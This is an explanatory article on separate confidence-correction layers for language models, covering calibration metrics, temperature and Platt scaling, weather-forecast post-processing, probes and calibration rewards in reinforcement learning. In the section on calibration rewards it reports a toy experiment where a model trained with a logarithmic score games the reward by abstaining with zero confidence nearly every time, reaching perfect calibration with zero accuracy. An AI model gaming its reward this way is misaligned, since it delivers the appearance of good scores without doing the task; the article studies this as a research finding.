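# Separate confidence correction layers for language models, and what happens when the underlying model changes

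## What a confidence correction layer is

A confidence correction layer is a separate module that takes signals from a model, such as its confidence in an answer, and returns a corrected probability that the answer is right, without changing the model itself. Such layers exist because language models' confidence figures are often wrong in a consistent way. For example, if a model's confidence is 95% on each of a thousand answers and 750 of them are right, anyone with that record can fit a correction that maps 95% to 75% and show users the corrected figure from then on.

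That map is a correction layer, about the smallest possible. Larger ones are neural networks with their own training data. The underlying language model, which produces the answers, is called the policy model, a term from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a system's rule for choosing its next action. Weather services have run similar layers on top of their forecast models for more than fifty years and have replaced those models many times, so they have far more experience with this arrangement than anyone in machine learning.

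The invented 95-and-75 case is close to what current models do. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked models from six companies 41 finance and insurance questions, three times each, and had them rate their confidence in every answer from 0 to 100. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90 or more, averaging 98.5, and got 82.9% of them right. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave 97 of its answers a confidence of 90 or more, averaging 94.5, and got 94.8% of those right. Part of OpenAI's gap may come from grading errors. Sánchez audited the automatic grader and found that its main fault was marking right answers wrong when they came in an unexpected form, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million", so the true overconfidence is probably somewhat smaller than 16 points.

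### Four measures on eight answers

Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. Formally, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1. No finite set of answers can establish that for every p, so people fall back on summary numbers, and the common ones measure different things. A small invented set makes the differences visible:

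| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 70% | 4 | 2 | 50% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Here the ECE is (4/8) × |0.95 − 0.75| + (4/8) × |0.70 − 0.50| = 0.20.

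The Brier score is the average squared difference between each answer's stated probability and its outcome, coded as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 95% has a squared difference of 0.05² = 0.0025, while a wrong one has 0.95² = 0.9025. The average over all eight answers is 0.259. Lower is better, and stating 50% for every answer would score 0.25, so these eight confidence figures are slightly worse than that.

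AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidence values, not their size. It is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Five right answers and three wrong ones make 15 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in six pairs, lower confidence in two and equal confidence in seven, so AUROC is (6 + 3.5)/15 = 0.63. Random ordering would give 0.5 and perfect ordering 1.

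A layer can easily do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Five of the eight answers are right, so a layer that gave every answer 62.5% confidence would have an ECE of zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and it would be useless for deciding which answers to check. ECE also depends on where the bin edges fall, which is one reason *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranks models by Brier score. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. However, it combines calibration and discrimination into one number, so a bad score does not show which of the two is poor.

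The distinction between calibration and ranking matters a great deal for a correction layer, because a model can be badly overconfident and still tend to give higher chances to the problems it solves. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve, and then let it try. On the 87 problems that survived an audit, its average stated chance was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Its ECE was 0.513, and its Brier score was 0.351, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Its AUROC was 0.714, so it still ranked the problems better than chance. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave a chance of 75% or more, and five of the other 70.

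As probabilities the numbers were dreadful, but there was information in their order, and information in the order is exactly what a simple correction can use. (Nine successes are a thin basis, and since the model listed only problems it rated at 50% or above, nobody knows how its lower ratings would have behaved.)

### Temperature scaling

The simplest standard correction has one adjustable number. It works on log-odds, or logits, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, and the scale runs off to infinity in both directions as p approaches certainty. The two numbers from the opening example become

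logit(0.95) = 2.94 and logit(0.75) = 1.10.

Temperature scaling divides the logit of a confidence p by a temperature T, then uses the sigmoid function σ to convert the result back to a probability, σ(logit(p)/T). For example, a confidence of 95% has a logit of 2.94. Dividing that by T = 2.68 gives 1.10, which corresponds to a corrected confidence of 75%. A temperature above 1 pulls every confidence towards 50%, and a temperature below 1 pushes it towards 0% or 100%.

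Many readers will know "temperature" as a setting that makes a chatbot's text more or less varied. Calibration uses the same formula, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026) explain in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*. A chatbot user chooses the temperature by preference, whereas someone calibrating a model fits T to a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

T = 2.68 corrects the 95% score exactly because it was calculated from that score alone. It lowers the 70% scores to 58%, which is still too high because only half of those answers are right. Fitting T to a whole set of answers means choosing the value that minimises cross-entropy, the average of −ln(probability given to what actually happened). For the eight answers, this gives T ≈ 2.97, a compromise that lowers 95% to 73% and 70% to 57%.

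Platt scaling adds a second parameter, so it can fit both points without a compromise. It computes σ(a × logit(p) + b), and *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) presents it alongside the one-parameter version. With a = 0.52 and b = −0.44, it corrects 95% to 75% and 70% to 50%.

| Version of the eight confidences | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.20 | 0.259 | 0.63 |
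| Temperature scaling, T = 2.68 | 0.04 | 0.222 | 0.63 |
| Platt scaling, a = 0.52, b = −0.44 | 0.00 | 0.219 | 0.63 |
| 62.5% for everything | 0.00 | 0.234 | 0.50 |

AUROC is the same in every row except the last because it depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every logit by the same positive number preserves that order, as does Platt scaling with a positive a. If a right answer and a wrong answer both have 95% confidence, no function of that 95% will separate them. To improve the ranking, a layer needs information beyond the confidence score.

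The perfect fit in the Platt row isn't a reason to prefer Platt scaling either, since two parameters will always fit two groups. Guo and colleagues compared corrections of differing flexibility on an image classifier with 100 categories. Its ECE was 16.5% before correction and 1.3% after temperature scaling. Matrix scaling, which has about ten thousand parameters at that size, raised the ECE to 25.5% because it fitted chance patterns in a small calibration set.

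Even a layer with a single parameter can be fitted badly when there is too little data. Mattei and Loureiro show that the fitting problem has a single minimum as long as the calibration set contains at least one mistake by the model. If it contains none, the best-fitting temperature is zero, and the layer assigns full confidence to every prediction.

With a commercial language model, the user often has no logits, only a probability stated in the text of the reply. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, 2024) shows that feeding stated probabilities into the usual software as though they were logits flattens them before any scaling happens. On film reviews, where the stated probabilities were overconfident and needed a temperature above 1, this procedure produced a temperature of 0.31. Converting the probabilities back to logits first,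 as in the calculation above, avoids the problem.

These statistical methods are old. Mattei and Loureiro trace the one-parameter version to a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox, who used it to test forecasts. The forecasts pass if the best-fitting temperature is 1.

### The weather version

A numerical weather model represents the atmosphere as a three-dimensional grid of points. Forecasters start it from an estimate of the current pressure, wind, temperature and moisture at every point. A computer then applies the equations of fluid motion and heat in steps of a few simulated minutes until it has a forecast for tomorrow or next week.

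A weather model can predict the large-scale flow well and still get the forecast for a particular town wrong. *Operational NWP Postprocessing* (Glahn, 2020) reports that in the mid-1960s the grid points of the main American model were 381 km apart at 60° latitude. Grids are far finer now, but the kinds of error listed in *Postprocessing of Numerical Model Output to Obtain Station Weather Forecasts* (Kalnay, 2003) are still familiar: the model's ground does not match the real terrain, it represents local influences poorly, and it does not output some quantities that people want, such as visibility. If a weather station sits in a valley that the model's terrain smooths over, the model's ground there is too high, so its temperatures will tend to be too cold day after day. Statistics can remove an error that repeats like this.

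Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry, two meteorologists at the US National Weather Service, described a method called model output statistics (MOS) in a December 1972 paper. The developer takes an archive of a model's past forecasts, pairs each one with what a weather station then observed, and fits a regression that predicts the observation from the forecast. NOAA's *What is MOS?* quotes their summary of the method as "the determination of the 'weather related' statistics of a numerical model".

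The established alternative, perfect prog, fitted its equations to observed states of the atmosphere and then applied them to forecasts. Glahn recalls that the equations worked poorly on forecasts, which made it obvious to him that they should be fitted using forecasts.

Dallavalle (2020), in *Post-Processing Weather Prediction Model Output in the United States National Weather Service*, gives the equation:

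Y = a₀ + a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + … + a_kX_k

Y is the estimate of the local weather element. The X's are predictors, mostly quantities from the model's forecast, but they can also include recent observations and facts about the site or season. The a's are coefficients, fitted by least squares to minimise the squared error over the archive. The developers added predictors one at a time, starting with the one that explained the most variation and then choosing whichever explained the most of what remained, until another predictor improved the fit too little. For maximum temperature, they settled on ten predictors.

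The fitted equations can be almost comically plain. Antolik (2012), in *Model Output Statistics (MOS)*, shows one for Columbus, Ohio, from 30 days of January 1994:

maximum temperature (°F) = −352 + 0.3 × thickness

Thickness is the model's forecast, in metres, of the vertical distance between two pressure levels in the lowest part of the atmosphere. This distance grows as the air warms. A forecast of 1,300 m gives a maximum temperature of 38 °F. Thickness alone accounted for 93% of the variation in Columbus's maximum temperatures that month but only 27% at another station, so the relationship depends on the place as well as the model.

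For probabilities the developers coded rain as 1 and no rain as 0 and ran the same regression. Antolik's equation for Columbus is

chance of rain = −0.234 + 0.007 × humidity + 0.478 (the last term only if humidity is 70% or more)

where humidity is again the model's forecast. At 80% humidity the chance of rain is 0.80, and at 60% it is 0.19. At 30% it is slightly negative, which is nonsense as a probability; Dallavalle notes that the method permits this.

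In January 1972, MOS rain probabilities replaced the ones that forecasters at the national centre had been making by judgement. In early temperature tests, MOS did about as well as the existing perfect-prog guidance and worse than the official human forecasts. But it could be much more accurate than uncorrected model output. Kalnay reports that for eight American stations in July and August 1997, the typical (root-mean-square) error of a one-day temperature forecast was 5.36 °C straight from the model and 2.29 °C after MOS.

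This gives a corrected temperature but doesn't show how far off it might be. In the 1990s, weather centres began running ensembles, which are sets of parallel forecasts that start from slightly different conditions and sometimes use different versions of the model's physics. When the forecasts in an ensemble disagree, the prediction is less certain. Ensembles have a calibration problem similar to the language model's. Their forecasts share biases and are usually too close together, so the actual weather falls outside their range too often.

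Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, proposed in 2005 to correct centre and spread together. In the form that Lang, Lerch and colleagues (2020), in *Remember the past*, use, temperature follows a normal distribution with

mean = b₀ + b₁ × (ensemble mean)

log(standard deviation) = g₀ + g₁ × (ensemble standard deviation)

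The logarithm keeps the standard deviation positive. With invented coefficients b₀ = 1.5, b₁ = 0.95, g₀ = 0.3 and g₁ = 0.4, an ensemble that averages 10 °C with a spread of 1 °C becomes a forecast of 11 °C with a spread of 2 °C. In the raw ensemble, 15 °C is five standard deviations from the mean, which makes it almost impossible. After correction it is two standard deviations away, and the chance of 15 °C or more is about one in forty. The g coefficients therefore act much like T, turning an overconfident forecast into a usable probability.

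They can also narrow a forecast. In the Pacific Northwest data that Gneiting and colleagues used, the corrected interval for air pressure was narrower than the range of the five ensemble members in about 28% of cases. Over the whole test, intervals meant to contain the outcome two-thirds of the time contained it 65.9% of the time.

### Separate code, borrowed coefficients

As software, all these corrections are independent of the model. They run after it in a different program, often maintained by different people, and editing them doesn't change the model. But the −352 in the Columbus equation came from one model's forecasts in one January, and a fitted T comes from one policy model's mistakes. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the calibration data and the later test data come from the same distribution, and replacing the policy model is an obvious way to break that assumption.

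Glahn and Lowry recognized the problem of model changes before they had a working system. Dallavalle quotes their 1968 condition that "the numerical model should have undergone little change" while the archive accumulated, and that it should be essentially the same when the equations go into use. This condition was already hard to meet, as their temperature forecasts kept a small bias they could not remove, which they suspected came from changes to the model during the sample period.

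Policy models also change, often without the user's involvement, so *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) limits its conclusions to the recorded model versions. The changes are not always improvements. Across the 15 models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested, Brier scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.367, and one of Google's more recent releases had the worst score, 0.367.

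How much this matters for a fitted correction seems to depend on the task. On film reviews, Wang and colleagues fitted a temperature of 1.12 to Anthropic's Claude 2, which lowered its confidence, and 0.64 to Claude 3 Sonnet, which raised it. A layer carried from one model to the other would have moved confidence in the wrong direction. When the task was to sort voice commands into 60 types, the two temperatures were 1.53 and 1.67, so the old value would probably have worked for the newer model. Whether a correction layer can be independent of its policy model, beyond being separate software, depends on how much of what it learned was about the questions rather than that particular model.

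## What the layer reads, and how closely that ties it to the model

How closely a correction layer is tied to its model depends partly on what the designer chooses to have it read. Anyone who can use a chatbot can collect questions and its answers, and with a bigger budget can ask each question thirty times. Getting token probabilities requires a provider that reveals them or a copy of the model, and getting hidden states requires a copy. Each of these inputs tends to tie the layer more closely to the model than the one before, but even a layer that reads only text can have one model's success rate built into it.

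### The text of the question and answer

In *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024) designed a layer called APRICOT for models that return only text. They tested it on Vicuna 7B, an open model, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Both models are long obsolete, so the scores are only of historical interest, but the design would work on any model that produces text.

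They first collected a model's answers to 12,000 trivia questions and marked them right or wrong. A separate embedding model turned each question into a vector, so that questions on similar subjects had similar vectors, and a clustering algorithm grouped questions whose vectors were close together. The training target for each question was the original model's accuracy on its group. If the model got three of five questions about opera composers right, the target would be 60% for all five, including the two it got wrong. Finally, they trained DeBERTaV3, a small language model, to predict the target from the question and answer.

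On the trivia questions, this layer ranked Vicuna's answers better than the probability Vicuna assigned to its own text (AUROC 0.83 against 0.79), but its ECE was higher (0.09 against 0.05). Training on plain right-or-wrong labels instead of group accuracies raised the ECE to 0.16. A version that read only the questions also did fairly well, so the layer had learned in large part which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.

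That knowledge goes out of date when the model changes. The layer will still run on the new model's text, but it was trained to predict the old model's accuracies. Vicuna answered 58% of the trivia test questions correctly, and GPT-3.5 answered 85%. A layer that had learned Vicuna's accuracies would start out about 27 points too low on GPT-3.5, unless it could detect the improvement from the wording of the answers. To repair it, someone has to run the question set on the new model, mark the answers and retrain the layer.

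### Agreement among repeated answers

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Confidence Calibration for Large Language Models*, asked each question 30 times and gave their layer only the pattern of agreement among the answers, not their wording. A model that names Canberra as the capital of Australia in 27 of 30 attempts is more likely to be right than one that names five different cities. The simplest estimate of confidence is the share of matching answers, which is 90% in the Canberra example. But answers with 90% agreement may not be right 90% of the time, so Li and colleagues trained a network to convert the pattern of agreement into a probability that an answer is right.

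The network works on a graph in which each of the 30 answers is a node. An embedding model turns the answers into vectors, and the similarity between two vectors is the weight of the link between their nodes. Each node is also labeled with its cluster's number, counting from the largest cluster to the smallest. A graph neural network, which computes a value for each node from the nodes linked to it, then gives each answer a probability of being right. Li and colleagues expected the network to carry over well to new conditions because its input doesn't include the topic or style of the answers.

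They tested this by training the layer on trivia answers from Meta's Llama 3 8B and applying it unchanged to Vicuna's answers:

| Layer, tested on Vicuna's trivia answers | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement graph, trained on Vicuna | 0.816 | 0.028 |
| Agreement graph, trained on Llama 3 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| APRICOT, trained on Vicuna | 0.783 | 0.068 |
| APRICOT, trained on Llama 3 | 0.76 | 0.13 |

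Both layers ranked answers nearly as well as before, but their calibration error roughly doubled. The two models' answers evidently had similar patterns of agreement, but the same amount of agreement corresponded to a different chance of being right for each model.

Small differences in these results deserve little weight. Li and colleagues also tested a fixed agreement formula followed by Platt scaling, and its AUROC on Vicuna's trivia answers fell from 0.79 to 0.53 when the scaling was fitted on Llama 3. AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked, and Platt scaling should not change that ranking, so something else probably differed between the two tests.

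Refitting needs fairly few labels. The ECE was 0.082 with 100 training examples from Llama 3 and 0.029 with 4,000. The larger burden is generating thirty answers to every question for as long as the layer is in use.

Agreement between answers can also mislead in two ways. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time produces the same graph as one that is reliably right, and Li and colleagues say they have no straightforward solution. The opposite failure occurs when a question has several right answers. Asked for a country on the Danube, a model can alternate between Austria, Hungary and Serbia, so its answers disagree even though all of them are right. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) reports that this problem is worse for larger models, such as those with 70 billion parameters, because they alternate among more of the correct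 answers. An upgrade could therefore make a model more accurate but less consistent, and a layer fitted to the old model would lower the new model's confidence when it should raise it.

### Token probabilities

As a language model writes, it computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word). These probabilities require no extra computation, but a designer has to decide which of them to use. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) compared the options on five open models and three sets of maths word problems.

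The probabilities of the final answer's tokens are a poor guide to whether it is correct. Once a model has written a wrong chain of reasoning, it usually gives the resulting wrong number a probability close to 1. Llama-3.1-8B got 35% of the hardest set right, and its answer-token confidence had an ECE of 0.62, implying average confidence of about 97%. Averaging over the whole response, including the reasoning, gave a lower ECE for every model on every set.

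The kind of average also matters. A single low-probability token lowers the geometric mean more than the ordinary mean. In an invented response with 19 tokens at a probability of 0.99 and one at 0.05, the ordinary mean is 0.94 and the geometric mean (the twentieth root of the product) is 0.85. The geometric mean was often the better choice, especially on the hardest problems.

Either average still needs correcting. Ma and colleagues used temperature or Platt scaling, and isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve of any shape to the marked answers. Fifty marked answers were enough for a substantial improvement, so refitting after a model change takes few marked answers.

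It is also necessary, at least when the new model comes from a different family. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems and the easiest of the three sets to compare, the best temperature for answer tokens was between 1.68 and 1.82 for the three models descended from Llama, but 3.19 and 3.90 for the two from Alibaba's Qwen family. For each model, the best temperatures for the three problem sets differed by at most 0.6, so the model's family apparently mattered more than the questions. That is encouraging for someone upgrading within a family, although the two Claude models in the earlier film-review test needed corrections in opposite directions.

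Ma and colleagues also moved corrections between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B without refitting them. On GSM8K, the temperature fitted to Llama neither helped nor hurt Qwen, but the one fitted to Qwen raised Llama's ECE from 0.17 to about 0.82. Giving every answer a confidence of zero would have produced about the same ECE, because Llama got 82% of those problems right. On the hardest set, the transferred corrections lowered ECE for both models, but Llama was so overconfident there that almost any reduction in confidence would have helped.

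### Hidden states

A layer can also read the model's internal activations, usually with a probe, a small classifier that takes the hidden state as input. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trains a confidence companion on hidden states while the policy model is still learning.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes a probe that detects harmful prompts but is built the same way as one that detects wrong answers. The developer picks one of the model's layers by testing every second one, averages that layer's activations over the prompt's tokens, subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation. A logistic regression, fitted on 4,000 prompts, turns the result into a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. The chosen layer, the means, the standard deviations, the regression weights and the threshold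 all come from the old model. To imitate what happens in practice after an update, the experiment keeps all five unchanged and applies them to the new model's activations.

If the new model's hidden states have a different length, the probe won't run, so the problem is easy to notice. It is worse if the length is the same, because the probe will run and return plausible-looking numbers. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) notes that Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B have the same number of layers and the same hidden size. A probe built for one would run on the other, but nothing makes the thousandth activation in Llama mean the same as the thousandth in Qwen. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) trains a separate neural network just to map one model's hidden states into another's space. So even giving the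 old probe usable input takes new training data and another learned component.

Further training of the same model also changes the hidden states. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a probe fitted to a base model scored 0.864. During reinforcement learning on coding tasks, the frozen probe's score fell steadily to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at every checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Refitting recovered about half of the loss. The other half remained, so the information had become harder for this kind of probe to read, and refitting more often would not have helped.

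These drawbacks would be justified if hidden states revealed things about correctness that nobody could learn from outside the model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether they do, using three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict whether, for example, Llama would answer a question correctly. One probe read Llama's hidden states for the question, and another read a different model's. On the full test sets, Llama's own states gave no advantage over the other model's.

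Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this was partly because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On the factual sets, two models agreed about 80% of the time in whether they answered correctly, so a good prediction for one is usually good for the other. They therefore looked separately at the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On the factual questions in this group, a model's own hidden states had an advantage, closing roughly 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect AUROC. They had no advantage on maths. Ashuach and colleagues think this is because whether a model can recall a particular fact depends on that model, whereas the difficulty of a maths problem depends mostly on the problem.

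These probes read the question before the model had written anything, so hidden states from the answer might contain more information. Still, such a small advantage, on the minority of questions where models differ, does little to justify a layer that has to be rebuilt with every update. A probe on a different model's hidden states would avoid part of the problem, because its input would stay the same when the policy model changed. Only its record of right and wrong answers would go out of date.

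### One layer for many models

Xiao and colleagues also work with the record, by training on answers from several models at once. Their generalized correctness model is Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, fine-tuned on answers from eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each training example contains a question, the name of the model that answered it, the answer, and a yes-or-no question about whether the answer is right. The probability of "yes" is the confidence. For comparison, they fine-tuned eight separate versions of Qwen3-8B, each on one model's answers.

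The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, and TriviaQA, the trivia collection that Ulmer and colleagues used.

| Test | ECE, specific | ECE, general | AUROC, specific | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, average of eight models | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.825 | 0.866 |
| TriviaQA, average of eight models | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.869 | 0.901 |
| Phi-3-mini on MMLU, new to the general layer | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.853 | 0.876 |
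| Qwen3-32B on MMLU, new to the general layer | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.876 | 0.877 |
| General layer trained on MMLU, tested on TriviaQA | 0.023 | 0.105 | 0.895 | 0.896 |
| The same after recalibration | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.895 | 0.896 |

The general layer ranked answers better than the specific layers for all eight models on both question sets, and its calibration was about the same. Part of this advantage comes from training on eight times as many examples as each specific layer. When Xiao and colleagues trained both kinds on Llama3.1-8B's task until they stopped improving, the general layer still had the higher AUROC (0.912 against 0.894) but the worse ECE (0.035 against 0.023).

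The rows for Phi-3-mini and Qwen3-32B are the most relevant to model changes. The general layer was trained without answers from either model, yet it beat the layer trained on Phi-3-mini and roughly tied with the one trained on Qwen3-32B. Changing the questions hurt calibration more than changing the model. When the layer moved from MMLU to TriviaQA, its ECE rose to 0.105, though its ranking did not get worse. Recalibrating on 5% of the new set's examples reversed most of that increase.

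This works partly because a model seems to have no special insight into its own answers. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B to predict which of Llama3-70B's answers were right, and its predictions were correct 84.4% of the time. Llama3-70B, trained on the same task, reached 80.7%. Qwen was better at answering the exam questions, so it was better at spotting Llama's mistakes. When the researchers hid the answers, the two models performed almost equally, at 78.2% and 77.6%.

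The general layer thus works partly by answering the question itself. Its accuracy depends only modestly on being told which model gave the answer. In a version given only the question and the chosen option, so that writing style could not identify the model, removing the model's name lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%, still above the specific layer's 74.5%. Removing the answer hurts performance more. For Llama3.1-8B, the general layer's AUROC was 0.89 with the full answer and 0.78 with the question alone.

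That makes the result hard to extend to a policy model much stronger than the layer. On questions that the layer, an 8-billion-parameter model, cannot answer itself, it would have little information beyond how often other models fail on similar questions. There are signs of this in the results for the two unseen models. Phi-3-mini's own estimate of whether it was right had an AUROC of 0.64, which the general layer raised to 0.88. Qwen3-32B's own estimate was already at 0.86, and the layer raised it by less than two points. A general layer may keep working through many model changes but become less useful with each one, until someone rebuilds it on a stronger base model.

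### Perfect prog against MOS

Weather services had to choose between a general correction and a specific one decades earlier. Suppose afternoons at a station are, on average, 12 °C warmer than the air 1,500 m up. A perfect-prog equation, fitted to observations, adds 12 °C to the model's upper-air forecast. If the model's upper-air forecasts are on average 2 °C too cold, the station forecasts will be too. An MOS equation, fitted to the same model's past forecasts, would add 14 °C and get the average right.

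Now suppose a new model forecasts the upper air correctly. The perfect-prog forecast becomes correct with no change to its equation, while the MOS forecast is 2 °C too warm until someone refits it. Perfect prog needs no refitting and no archive of the model's forecasts, but it leaves the model's bias in the forecast. MOS removes that bias, which ties it to the model it was fitted to.

Both errors appeared together in Canada. On 11 September 2001, the Canadian Meteorological Centre introduced a new version of its regional forecast model that treated the land surface differently. The centre had used perfect-prog equations throughout the 1990s and had recently replaced them with a form of MOS, so it could run both on the new model's output and compare them. It based the MOS equations on several hundred cases from the old model and a few weeks of forecasts from the new one, and gave the new model's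 forecasts extra weight. The comparison covered about 220 stations but lasted only three weeks, in a single season.

The new model was too cold, especially around the warmest part of the day. The perfect-prog forecasts were too cold in much the same way, except at the shortest ranges. The MOS forecasts had a smaller error in the opposite direction. Most of their training cases came from the old model, whose bias varied more over the day, so the equations were still correcting for an error that had partly gone away.

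MOS also accounted for more of the variation in temperature, by about 3 percentage points at short range and 2 points at 48 hours. The centre removed each station's average error before calculating those figures, so this gain comes on top of the smaller bias. For wind, the difference was larger. Eighteen hours ahead, MOS put the wind speed in the right category 53% of the time, against 36% for perfect prog and 39% for the model with no correction at all. (The MOS forecasts were for the highest wind over three hours and the others for the wind at one moment, and the centre scored each against its own definition, so the gap is only approximate.)

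For rain, however, MOS had only slightly better Brier scores than perfect prog for the first 18 hours, and after the first day the two methods were about level. The developers had left the model's own precipitation forecasts out of the MOS rain equations because earlier tests had shown that the forecasts' statistics were too unstable to rely on. MOS therefore used predictors much like those in perfect prog, which may be why it had so little advantage.

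## Training confidence separately from the model or inside it

The corrections described so far start from a finished model. A developer can also train for confidence while the model is still learning to answer, because that training already produces the large numbers of answers marked right or wrong that a correction layer needs. The developer can put the result in the model's own weights or in a separate network. This choice matters when the model changes, because confidence stored in the weights is kept when those weights are reused and lost when they are retired.

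### What the standard reward leaves out

The methods in this section build on reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a common way to train models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes a group of responses to the same question, and the program gives each a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if wrong. Training makes the better responses more probable. In a widely used version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a response's advantage measures how much better it is than the rest of its group. The advantage is the response's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight responses are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

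This reward doesn't depend on confidence, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tracked Qwen3-8B during GRPO training. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, but by the end it solved only about 40% of them.

### A reward for calibrated statements

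The most direct remedy is to have the model state its confidence and reward it for stating it well. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, answers, writes a short analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and then gives a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

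where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier penalty for a single answer. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81, and a wrong one at 20% earns −0.04.

Damani and colleagues prove that a model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, where the reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² increases with p, a more likely answer gives a higher expected reward. A model that gives an answer it knows to be wrong, with a confidence of zero, avoids the calibration penalty but gets a reward of zero.

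Some other proper scoring rules lack this property. If the logarithmic score replaces the squared error, an answer with a 20% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.30 at best, while a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0. The researchers tried this in a toy game in which the model had to predict the next draw from five options and could answer −1 to abstain. The model trained on the logarithmic score soon answered −1 with zero confidence nearly every time, for an ECE of 0 and an accuracy of 0. (On real questions the same reward did no such damage, and accuracy was only 2.6 points below that of the Brier version.)

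The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph, with some of the necessary paragraphs removed. ECE was 0.37 with plain RLVR and 0.03 with RLCR. On six other question sets, it was 0.46 with RLVR and 0.21 with RLCR, leaving substantial error that a correction layer could still reduce. The written analysis accounts for part of RLCR's gain. Without it, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09, though its responses were less than half as long.

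Another weakness of RLCR is that it learns only from the confidence values the model produces during training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that before any such training, three small open models gave confidence values below 0.5 less than 5% of the time. They also show that the training signal for a given value is proportional to how often the model produces it, so a model that gives 95% almost every time gets very little training on giving 60%. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

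To fix this, they add a round of ordinary fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning, using responses whose confidence targets cover the whole range from 0 to 1. This lowered RLCR's average ECE on eight maths sets from 0.145 to 0.086, but it required sampling 50 responses to each training question.

### Separate updates in the same weights

RLCR applies one combined reward to everything the model writes, so a badly chosen confidence figure also discourages the reasoning that came before it. Ma and colleagues argue that the goals of accuracy and calibration conflict whenever a model is overconfident. The model can lower its average confidence by giving fewer high-confidence responses, but those responses tend to be right.

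The proof treats the model's accuracy as a fixed target. But an overconfident model can also close the gap between its confidence and its accuracy by getting more answers right, so the calibration objective partly agrees with the accuracy reward. The proof therefore shows how a conflict could arise, but not that there must be one overall, and only experiments can show how much accuracy is lost.

DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization) separates the updates by token. The model reasons and answers, then writes a marker and a confidence figure. The tokens before the marker receive an advantage based only on whether the answer was right, and the confidence tokens receive one based only on the gap between the stated confidence and a target. The target is the average of the share of the group's responses that were right and the response's own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if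 it was wrong. If two of eight responses are right, the target is 0.625 for those two and 0.125 for the other six.

Averaging in the group's success rate makes the signal less noisy. Without it, accuracy over five maths sets fell from 60.8% to 58.7%. But the reward is flawed because it uses the absolute gap, which is not a proper scoring rule. In the two-out-of-eight example, a model that couldn't tell its right responses from its wrong ones would get the highest reward by stating 12.5% every time, although it is right 25% of the time.

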